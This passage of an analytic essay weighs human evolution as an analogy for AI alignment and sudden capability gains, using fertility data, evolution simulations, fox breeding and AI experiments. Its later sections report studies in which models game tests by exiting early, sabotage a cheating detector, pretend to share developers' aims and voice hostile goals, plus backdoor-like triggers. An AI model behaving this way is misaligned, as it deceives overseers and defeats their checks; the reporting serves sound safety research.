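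The other measures can't fill that gap, because they can change even when individual ability doesn't. A person born 15,000 years ago could probably have learned algebra as well as people do now, yet human power over the environment has grown enormously since then. Similarly, AI could improve steadily and still transform world output abruptly.

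## What birth rates and behaviour show about human departure from genetic fitness

The choice of measure matters as much for the alignment argument, which depends on humans having departed from what natural selection favoured. By population, now more than eight billion, the species looks like a great reproductive success, but many people choose to raise fewer children than they could. Sotala doubts that fitness was ever the target, and even people who accept that it was disagree about whether humans have missed it.

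### Rival ways of keeping score

Soares argued in 2022 that people do not try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, even when they love their children. He imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves the same useful functions by calculation and with more foresight, along with an adjustment to make up for any lost appeal to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects his readers would too. He also asks whether parents would stop loving children who exchanged their DNA for silicon, since love that survived the exchange could not have been love of the genes.

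Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, considers the same history a success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by counting copies of the genes that define a species. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude higher. This roughly fits population figures, since there are at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, or about one for every 30,000 people. Cannell would count it as a failure if a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. He takes the lack of any known ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities as a sign that such failures are uncommon.

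The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as one commenter observed, intelligent species may be rare. But Cannell's main point doesn't depend on them. People have been reshaping the world to suit their desires for about 10,000 years, and copies of human genes have multiplied enormously in that time. He concludes that any gap between those desires and genetic fitness has made little difference to fitness.

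Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses a broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024), which describes natural selection in its widest sense as favouring whatever tends to exist, including ideas and rocks as well as genes. By this standard humanity could do very well, since it may spread to other galaxies and last a very long time. One reply was that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so a powerful species would probably pursue both regardless of its goals. This seems right, and it makes Grace's measure a poor test of alignment, because an AI system that replaced humanity and lasted for a billion years would also pass.

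### Why population size is an awkward measure

Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) emphasize in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that a person's fitness relative to the rest of the population matters most in evolution. If every couple raises three children instead of two, the next generation is 50% larger, but no gene becomes proportionally more common.

The two measures can even give opposite results. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic of Cannell, described a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while each copy of it makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Suppose each individual has one parent, and carriers always have 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers. Without the gene the population grows by 20% per generation, but if everyone has the gene it shrinks by 12%. A gene that starts in 1% of the population reaches half of it after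 about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. Natural selection favours the gene throughout, even though the population eventually shrinks towards extinction.

Cannell replied that a measure can't be right if such a gene scores highest on it, and that competition between groups and species works against these genes. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all the selection that shaped human brains happened within the human lineage, among genes competing to become more common. The alignment argument compares that process to a training run, so the relative measure suits the argument better. Absolute measures also give odd results. One commenter suggested using a species' total body mass, but cattle score higher than humans on that measure because people breed them for food.

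In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre conceded that natural selection has no preferences about the future, so "misaligned" is the wrong word. This concession doesn't affect the narrower claim that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced planners who try to achieve something else, and the analogy with AI needs only that claim.

### Birth rates and the size of the species

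The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or somewhat more where many children die. For 2026 the UN figure is 2.23, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it doesn't reflect recent declines in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate at most 2.19, just under a global replacement rate of 2.20. They acknowledge that a gap this small could be measurement error.

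Many countries have fertility rates far below replacement. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having...* (2026) reports a UN count of 131 countries and areas below the replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman, with about 68% of the world's people. In the table below, South Korea's figure comes from Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, and the others, for 2025, come from Qazinform. The last two columns show how large later generations would be if the rate stayed the same and nobody migrated.

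| Country | Births per woman | Next generation | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.8 | 38% | 6% |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 41% | 7% |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 48% | 11% |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 72% | 37% |

Even so, humans are far from failing by Cannell's measure. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) gives a projection of 1.8 births per woman worldwide in 2100. At that rate, a population of ten billion would take about 2,000 years to fall to the number of wild chimpanzees. Cannell also refuses to count a future decline as evidence, since it has not happened.

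However, the population grew mainly because fewer children died, which is a problem for his interpretation. Parents wanted their children to live, and by acting on that wish they raised the population whether or not anyone wanted it to be larger. Once nearly all children survived, parents had fewer of them.

A worldwide fall in births doesn't lower everyone's relative fitness, because someone with two children is above average in a population that averages 1.5. To test whether a behaviour lowers relative fitness, researchers have to compare people who made different choices.

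### Whether small families pay off later

Having few children could be a good genetic strategy if those children became richer and had more descendants as a result. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and three co-authors tested this idea on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but not more grandchildren.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more. Most of these advantages persisted, though more weakly, among their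 children and grandchildren. But people from small families, and their descendants, did not have more children.

The team also estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up the future children they expected each living descendant to have, weighted by relatedness (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on). The number of children a person had strongly predicted this total. Having fewer children therefore reduced a person's genetic success, even though it brought their descendants more money and status.

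In Iceland, each extra sibling lowered a person's lifetime number of children by an average of only 0.07, according to *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*. If children with one sibling go on to have two children each, a couple with two children has four grandchildren. Children with five siblings would then have 1.72 children each, so a couple with six children would have about ten grandchildren. If each further sibling had the same effect, the number of grandchildren would keep rising until a couple had about 15 children.

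These studies cover only a few generations in peaceful countries, and inherited wealth might matter more in a famine or a war. Chance also has a large effect on a person's genetic legacy. In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, a person's number of children explained about 28% of the variation in expected genetic contribution ten generations later, while the number of grandchildren explained 57%. Stulp and colleagues also note that in a growing population, a well-timed birth may add more to fitness than extra births do. None of this suggests that one or two children is the best number for spreading one's genes.

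### How much people want children

Some people have small families by choice, and others because they could not have more. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that many people end up with fewer children than they want because they spend years on education, work and the search for a suitable partner, and by then they are less able to conceive.

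But most people don't want many children. In 2014 the demographers Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan reviewed surveys from across Europe and found that two was the most common ideal. A couple who want two children and have them have satisfied a real desire for children, though they could have increased their genetic fitness by having several more.

Natural selection might raise that limit if the number of children people have depends partly on their genes. Twin studies collected in *The Biodemography of Fertility* attribute to genes 24–43% of the variation among women and 24–28% among men. The Icelandic study casts doubt on such estimates, because an apparent heritability of about 14% among 8,456 pairs of siblings disappeared once the analysis allowed for other influences siblings share.

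The breeding formula from the earlier discussion of friendliness shows how fast natural selection could raise fertility. If births vary about as much as they would by chance, the typical child's parent has roughly one more child than the average adult. Average fertility would then rise by 0.25 children per generation if heritability were 0.25, but by only 0.05 if it were 0.05.

In 2013 *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* used this kind of reasoning to argue that a recent rise in births was the start of a return to above-replacement fertility in developed countries. That has not happened so far, and the United States, Britain and France now have 1.5 to 1.6 births per woman. According to Qazinform, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the average country loses about 0.062 births per woman each year. Over a 30-year generation, that is a loss of about 1.9 births per woman,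 more than seven times the gain from natural selection at the higher heritability. Natural selection may well be strengthening the desire for children, but social change is currently much faster.

### Two children raised, or twenty by donation

Sperm donation shows the difference between wanting children and wanting copies of one's genes. Suppose a man has one copy of a gene variant, which each of his children has a 50% chance of inheriting. He can raise two children, or donate sperm from which other families have twenty children in total. In either case, each child later has two children.

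| | Two children raised | Twenty by donation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected copies among his children | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that none of them inherits the variant | 25% | about 1 in a million |
| Expected copies among his grandchildren | 1 | 10 |

A man can donate sperm in a few clinic visits and still spend two decades raising two children. Helping relatives have children would be a poor substitute for donating. A niece or nephew has a 25% chance of sharing a given genetic variant with him by descent, compared with 50% for his own child. He would therefore have to help his siblings have 40 extra children to match twenty donor children.

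TekhneMakre cites the small number of men who are keen to donate sperm as evidence that people don't pursue fitness. The number of donors is an imperfect measure of interest, because clinics turn many applicants away and many countries limit how many families can use one donor. Payment is better evidence, because clinics generally pay or compensate donors, whereas men who wanted copies of their genes as much as they want houses would pay the clinics. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined men giving up their life savings to donate. Biologists who understand how donating would spread their genes aren't known for donating in large numbers either, so ignorance isn't the main reason for the lack of interest.

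Cannell points to men who make great efforts, and in some cases commit serious crimes, to father children by sperm donation. TekhneMakre accepts these examples but thinks such men are very rare. Cannell also argues that individual failures prove nothing, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce. But a man who never thinks of donating is not trying to spread his genes that way, unlike an animal that fights for mates and always loses.

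No human ancestor had access to a sperm bank, so natural selection could not favour a desire to use one. It favoured attachments to sex, to partners and to children whom people know. Stulp and colleagues hold that no organism has a general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness. Sperm banks, like the ice cream in Pope's example, were missing from the ancestral environment, and AI developers could often close a gap of this kind with further training.

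### What each explanation implies for AI

Kaplan and colleagues attribute low fertility to changed surroundings. Among hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed mother conceived again sooner. Money has no such direct effect on the body. Modern economies also reward long schooling, so parents who want successful children invest more in each child and have fewer. The counterpart in AI is a distribution shift, which developers could respond to by training the system in its new surroundings. If Pope is right that ancient and modern people are like separate training runs, developers should also expect this training to change what the system values.

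Kaplan and colleagues proposed that below-replacement fertility occurs largely among more educated people, but the recent decline doesn't fit this well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that births have fallen most outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They conjecture that modern life in general makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. If specialists can't agree on why people's behaviour changed even after it happened, AI developers may struggle to predict which changes in a system's surroundings will change its behaviour.

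Contraception is a simpler explanation. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists it as "adaptive lag", meaning that birth control separated sex from reproduction and human psychology has not yet adapted. But fertility began to fall in France in the early nineteenth century and in most of Europe between 1880 and 1920, long before the contraceptive pill. Many couples evidently wanted fewer children already, and better methods made that easier. For AI, this suggests that a new option can reveal a preference a system already had, even if earlier tests showed no sign of it.

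Hanson thinks cultural evolution has gone wrong and that falling fertility is one result. In a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that the world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that famine, war and disease eliminated those with harmful customs. In his view, today's cultures are merging into a single rich and peaceful one, so little removes bad norms, while activists keep changing norms faster. He expects artificial minds to have the same flaw if they inherit human habits of cultural evolution or if people force them to match human culture.

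Hanson compares changes in AI values with changes in human values in a September 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He thinks current language models are more law-abiding and considerate than most people, and that the worry is about how their values might change later. Human values have also changed quickly over the past 150 years, because people get most of them from culture rather than DNA. He therefore asks why people who fear that AI values will drift don't worry as much about their descendants' values.

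This account makes good behaviour at release less reassuring, since a system's values could still change as it learned from people and other systems. Retraining would help only if the people in charge still had sound values. However, selection clearly still acts on cultures, though Hanson does not measure how strongly. The Amish, for example, double in number about every twenty years. One commenter on Cannell's post expects groups like them to inherit the world, while another thinks no community is immune to the wider culture. If high-fertility groups keep growing and retain their members, the present decline in birth rates could be temporary.

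### An AI that cared about people as people care about fitness

On the optimistic reading, an AI that cared about human welfare as humans care about fitness would have strong attachments to things that usually accompany welfare. It might be as devoted to the people it knew as parents are to their children. Human genes multiplied as humans gained power, and people might similarly flourish as the AI gained power. Even limited concern could be enough for this. If an AI made the world economy a million times larger and spent 1% of it on people, they would have 10,000 times as much as they have now.

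The pessimistic reading compares an AI to the man who raises two children and ignores the clinic. The AI might look after some people well and leave the rest without help that would take almost none of its resources. It might also find something that satisfied its attachments better than people do, much as parents might go on loving children who no longer had DNA. Spending 1% of a vast economy on such substitutes would do nothing for people. Soares expects an outcome like this, and he thinks the system would care about human objections no more than people care that contraception defeats the reproductive function of sex.

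The two sides also disagree about how much human success so far shows. TekhneMakre argues that people became numerous while gaining power for other reasons, and that what they want will become clearer once they no longer need that power. An AI that still depended on people to build its computers would likewise have reason to keep those people healthy, whatever it valued.

Cannell's optimism depends on many AI systems existing. If most of them care somewhat about people, he expects their differing peculiar desires to cancel out and the shared concern to remain. He is less hopeful about a single system that suddenly takes over, which he compares to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He gives a 50–90% chance that the world under that person would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and calls the remaining risk high. Having many systems may not be enough, though. A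 commenter on Hanson's September post pointed out that those defending humanity have to win every time, because systems that want to wipe it out need to succeed only once.

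## Experiments with simulated evolution, bred animals and trained AI models

Researchers can experiment on simulated animals, captive foxes and neural networks by making the kinds of changes they can't make to human history, such as removing contraception or altering people's drives. Most of these experiments bear on the alignment argument, because they show when selection or training produces goals that differ from the criterion used to select or train. Fewer bear on the takeoff argument, and those mostly test whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow.

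### Simulated animals that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether animals could learn if natural selection were the only feedback from outside. Each of their simulated animals had two small neural networks. An evaluation network, whose inherited parameters stayed fixed for life, rated how good the animal's situation was. An action network chose the animal's moves. Its initial parameters were also inherited, but they changed with experience, making the animal more likely to repeat moves that had led to better-rated situations. Natural selection could therefore shape what the animals treated as good, but they learned only from their own ratings.

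Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

The original researchers published no statistical tests and did not report many of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world as a 100-by-100 grid with plants, predators and trees to hide in. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of animal and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

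| Kind of animal | Average steps until the whole population died |
|---|---|
| Learns and evolves | 1,075 |
| Learns only | 1,015 |
| Moves at random | 864 |
| Evolves only | 837 |

The order of the top two rows agrees with the original result, but evolution added only 6% to the survival time of animals that could learn. Evolution without learning did slightly worse than random movement. The time limit may have hidden some of evolution's benefit, since 479 of the 4,000 populations that learned and evolved were still alive at the end.

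The experiment is relevant to the second step of the alignment argument, which says that brains pursue things that accompanied fitness rather than fitness itself. It shows that selection can work through inherited goals. But it can't show that selection would have produced such goals, because the researchers built the evaluation network into every animal.

An inherited or built-in goal can also be a bad one. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) simulated 500 agents in a world with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. The agents' reward was the energy they gained or lost. Each parent lost a third of its energy when mating, so agents that tried it learned to avoid it. They came to reproduce about once every 3,000 steps, although the average agent was 1,000 steps old. After 15,000 steps the population had almost disappeared.

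The population survived when the researchers set the reward for mating at zero or above, however much energy mating used. Zero was enough because almost every other action except eating had a negative reward. Rewarding energy had seemed sensible, since an agent without it dies, but it didn't account for the population's need to reproduce. The researchers had fixed the reward by hand, so evolution could not correct it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that in animals such a system of rewards must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

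Many of the surviving agents never learned to tell food from poison. They survived despite their mistakes because they saved energy by doing nothing. When the researchers made the poison weaker, populations that only evolved also survived, and they came to choose the right plants faster than populations that both evolved and learned. Learning can therefore protect a poor design from selection. Developers face a similar problem if a system compensates for a flaw well enough that their tests don't detect it.

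### When a stand-in works better than the goal itself

The animals in these simulations had goals other than fitness because the researchers gave them no way to pursue fitness directly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested what would happen if agents could pursue it directly. They defined fitness as the amount of food an agent ate in its life, then searched for the reward that would lead a learning agent to eat the most. The possible rewards included one for eating and nothing else.

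In one test, the agent lived in a grid of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. Each agent lived for 10,000 steps, and the team averaged the results over 200 runs.

| What the agent found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
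| Mostly doing what it had not done recently, and to a lesser extent eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one with no reward at all. It planned its moves using a model of the world that could not represent where the worm might have gone, so it predicted food where it had found food before and got stuck there. A reward for novelty kept the agent moving through all three corridors, even though its model was still wrong.

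The other test used two boxes of food, which the agent had to open before it could eat. The best of about 54,000 possible reward functions rewarded the agent for opening a box, although an opened box was worth nothing until the agent ate. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. An agent rewarded for opening them practised anyway, so it could already open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

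A simpler case shows where the advantage comes from. An animal lives for 40 seasons and eats either red or blue berries in each. One kind is nourishing and gives it a 20% chance of offspring that season, while the other gives it a 10% chance. An animal that finds only offspring rewarding might try each kind for ten seasons and then keep to whichever brought more offspring, choosing at random after a tie. Births are so infrequent that it picks the better berry only about 73% of the time. An animal that finds sweetness rewarding can choose after one bite. If the sweeter berry is the nourishing one in 95% of habitats, these are the expected results:

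| What the animal finds rewarding | Expected offspring |
|---|---|
| Offspring, without knowing which berry is nourishing | 6.5 |
| Sweetness | 7.8 |
| Offspring, knowing from the start which berry is nourishing | 8.0 |
| Sweetness, once a very sweet berry with little nourishment is available | 4.0 |

An ignorant animal does better with sweetness as its reward, because sweetness gives quick and reliable feedback, while a well-informed animal does best by wanting offspring. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that an agent that fully understood how the world works would be fittest if it wanted as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, it does better if it finds eating and sex rewarding. The last row is a small example of the alignment argument, since a reward that was nearly perfect in one set of habitats does badly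 when a new option appears.

These results support the explanation in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that natural selection favored stand-ins because human ancestors had to act before they could understand nutrition. They also limit what that explanation implies for AI, because the advantage of a stand-in depends on the learner's ignorance and short life, and a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than the animal in the first row. Developers still use stand-ins, such as a rater's approval, but mostly because they can't measure what they want.

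### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017), Lyudmila Trut describes how she stood by each cage in thick gloves, opened the door, put a stick inside and scored the fox's reaction. The calmest foxes became the parents of the next generation.

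Early on, even the tamest foxes only tolerated people. In the sixth generation, a few pups, whom the team called "elite", whined for attention and licked the researchers' hands. The shares of elite foxes in generations 10 and 20 below come from a 1999 paper by Trut, as quoted by PBS. The last column estimates how far the average fox was from the elite threshold, assuming that tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread.

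| Generation | Elite foxes | Average tameness, in standard deviations from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2.1 below |
| 10 | 18% | 0.9 below |
| 20 | 35% | 0.4 below |
| 58 | about 70% | 0.5 above |

By this estimate, average tameness rose each generation by 0.28 standard deviations between generations 6 and 10, by 0.05 over the next ten generations and by 0.02 after that. We would expect this slowdown if selection was using up differences already present among the founders. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* also concludes, from the rapid change in the first ten generations, that the founders already had these differences.

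Trut tested whether the tameness was genetic by moving embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Tame pups ran to greet people while their aggressive foster mother growled and threw them back into the nest.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, showed that the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment were farm-bred rather than wild. Their ancestors came from farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and some farm foxes were already friendly by the 1920s. Belyaev also chose unusually calm foxes as founders. When he tried a similar project with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

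In their critique, Lord and colleagues mainly disputed Belyaev's further claim that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. They found that patchy coats and floppy ears had appeared on the Canadian farms before the experiment. Curled tails occurred in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and patchy coats in 12% and 1%. Both populations were small enough for chance to produce such differences.

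According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut replied to critics that fewer than 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the history but argues that the critics' test for a domestication trait excludes features found in nearly all domestic animals. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for the same traits. For the alignment argument, the dispute weakens the foxes as evidence that selecting for one trait brings unrelated side effects, but it does not cast doubt on the increase in tameness.

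The foxes give Christiano's breeding comparison some support. Selection on outward behaviour produced animals that seek out people, rather than ones that merely sit still during a test. The founders' history makes the comparison with AI closer in one way, because developers who fine-tune a pretrained model also strengthen tendencies it already has.

Breeding foxes for friendliness could produce behaviour that surprised the breeders. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with an elite fox called Pushinka, who came to follow her around like a dog. One evening Pushinka heard the footsteps of the night guard, a stranger to her, and ran at him, barking until Trut spoke to him calmly. The breeders had used a test at the cage door to select for friendliness towards people in general, and had produced an animal that could be fierce towards one person out of loyalty to another. This is an anecdote about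 one fox, but the cage-door test could not have revealed the behaviour. The experiment also left the foxes' abilities and power over people much as they were, so it provides little evidence about whether friendliness would survive a large increase in either.

### AI agents that learn the wrong goal

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested directly for the kind of failure Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. Their *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, is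 called goal misgeneralization.

The training score had been correct, since the agent earned a reward only for getting the coin. But the agent had no way to tell "get the coin" from "go right" in those levels, so more training on them would not have helped. When the team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

In another of their games, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting far more than they could use, much as people keep their taste for sugar where food is plentiful.

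Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, even though it could observe its losses. They also gave the language model Gopher worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model had to ask for the missing values before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was.

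These experiments show that a network trained by gradient descent can learn a goal other than the intended one, which is the central possibility in the alignment argument. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers chose tasks in which the two goals coincided during training. The CoinRun agent also may not have had a goal, only a habit of moving right. The agents began with random parameters and knew nothing outside their games, so they could not have worked out what the designers wanted. Language models often can, so experiments on them are more informative.

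### How narrow training can change a model broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* how they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. On a larger set of questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

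A control experiment showed that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the answers contained the same flaws but the model did not become hostile. The implied intention to harm an unsuspecting user seems to have changed the model.

A calculation with Bayes' rule shows why the explanation could matter so much. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability that the character giving its answers is malicious, and training updates that probability. If a malicious programmer leaves an undisclosed flaw in half of all answers and a careless one does so in a tenth, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by five, and after five of them the probability is about 97%. If the user has asked for insecure code, either programmer would supply it, so the odds would not change. Real training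 does not work exactly this way, but the example fits the results.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

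The effect also depends on the model. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examined why the change spreads. The team trained models to give bad medical advice and found that they could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes elsewhere. Models that behaved badly in general achieved the same result in training with a smaller change to their parameters than models that did so only in medicine. This supports the view that gradient descent favours simple solutions, though the simple solution in this case was dangerous.

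Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their model on bad examples. Anthropic studied whether the same thing could happen when a model learned to cheat during ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were known to be vulnerable to such cheating. In one cheat, the program exits early so that the automatic tests appear to have passed.

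Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When it answered a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning showed about half the time that it was pretending to share its developers' aims.

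Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned in many agentic tasks. Tests limited to conversation would have missed this misalignment. The change from conversations to agentic tasks is a distribution shift like the one in CoinRun, but this model understood far better what its developers wanted.

The researchers found three remedies. They could prevent the cheating, broaden the safety training to cover agentic tasks as well, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. When they did this with a one-line change to the instructions, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

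Inoculation prompting shows that two models can earn their scores through the same behaviour and end up with very different motives, depending on what the behaviour implied during training. This supports the alignment argument's claim that a score doesn't determine a goal. But it also shows that developers can influence which goal a model gets by means that evolution lacked, since natural selection offers no way to tell an animal why a behaviour succeeds.

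The models moved towards the villain, a type of character common in human writing, rather than acquiring strange goals comparable to a taste for ice cream. This suggests that human concepts shape how a language model generalises from its training, which makes failures easier to recognise but not always easier to predict. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. They also trained a model to follow the aims of the benevolent Terminator from the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the aims of the murderous Terminator from that film.

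### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Experiments with models of different sizes are relevant to the takeoff argument's third step, that some small changes in design bring very large gains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. In one, simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose steeply in the larger ones. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the trend from the smaller models.

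Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the choice of measure creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten digits long and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
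|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough in the second. The tests supported this explanation. When the team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to GPT-3's arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The team also made vision networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

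Similarly, the share of elite foxes stayed at zero for five generations while the foxes grew calmer, because only animals that had passed a threshold counted as elite.

But a harsh measure can be the right one. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, and many long tasks fail if any step fails. A smooth improvement in ability may therefore produce a jump in usefulness. The reply showed that developers could often predict such a jump by measuring the components.

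Later work found that the choice of measure does not fully explain sudden gains in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even on measures that gave partial credit.

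Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many copies of the same small network from different random starting parameters. On some tasks, nearly every copy either learned the skill well or failed, and the chance of success rose gradually with network size. Researchers who train only one large model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump in ability when the probability of success has changed only gradually. The difference between success and failure is still large for a single system, and its developers would not know in advance which to expect.

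Something similar can happen within one training run. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face sometimes memorize their training examples and fail on all others, then begin to answer the others correctly much later, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did the addition. The parts it needed had been forming gradually, but its score on new problems stayed low because it was still relying on memorized answers.

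The question is narrower in 2026 but still open. Many reported jumps disappear under a better measure, but some skills seem to have thresholds, and partial progress towards them can be hard to see without looking inside the network. None of these experiments found a small change that brought large gains across most fields at once, as the takeoff argument requires. They also mostly varied a model's size or the length of its training and kept the method the same. Yudkowsky worries that someone will find a better method, and experiments on existing methods can't rule that out.

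### What follows without the human case

The alignment argument no longer depends on human evolution as an existence proof. CoinRun and its successors show that a network trained by gradient descent can competently pursue the wrong goal, and the cheating experiment shows that this can happen to a language model trained on a real company's tasks. The experiments also show that changing a small part of the training can greatly reduce the problem, which human history could not show. Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped, as did one line of instructions or a few hundred good examples.

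The people who made these repairs all knew beforehand what had gone wrong. The problem is harder when nobody has thought to test for the flaw and the system can detect when it is being tested. An experiment could approximate this harder case by having one team plant a hidden goal in a model and another team try to find and remove it, though it would still not cover a system that can prevent its own correction.

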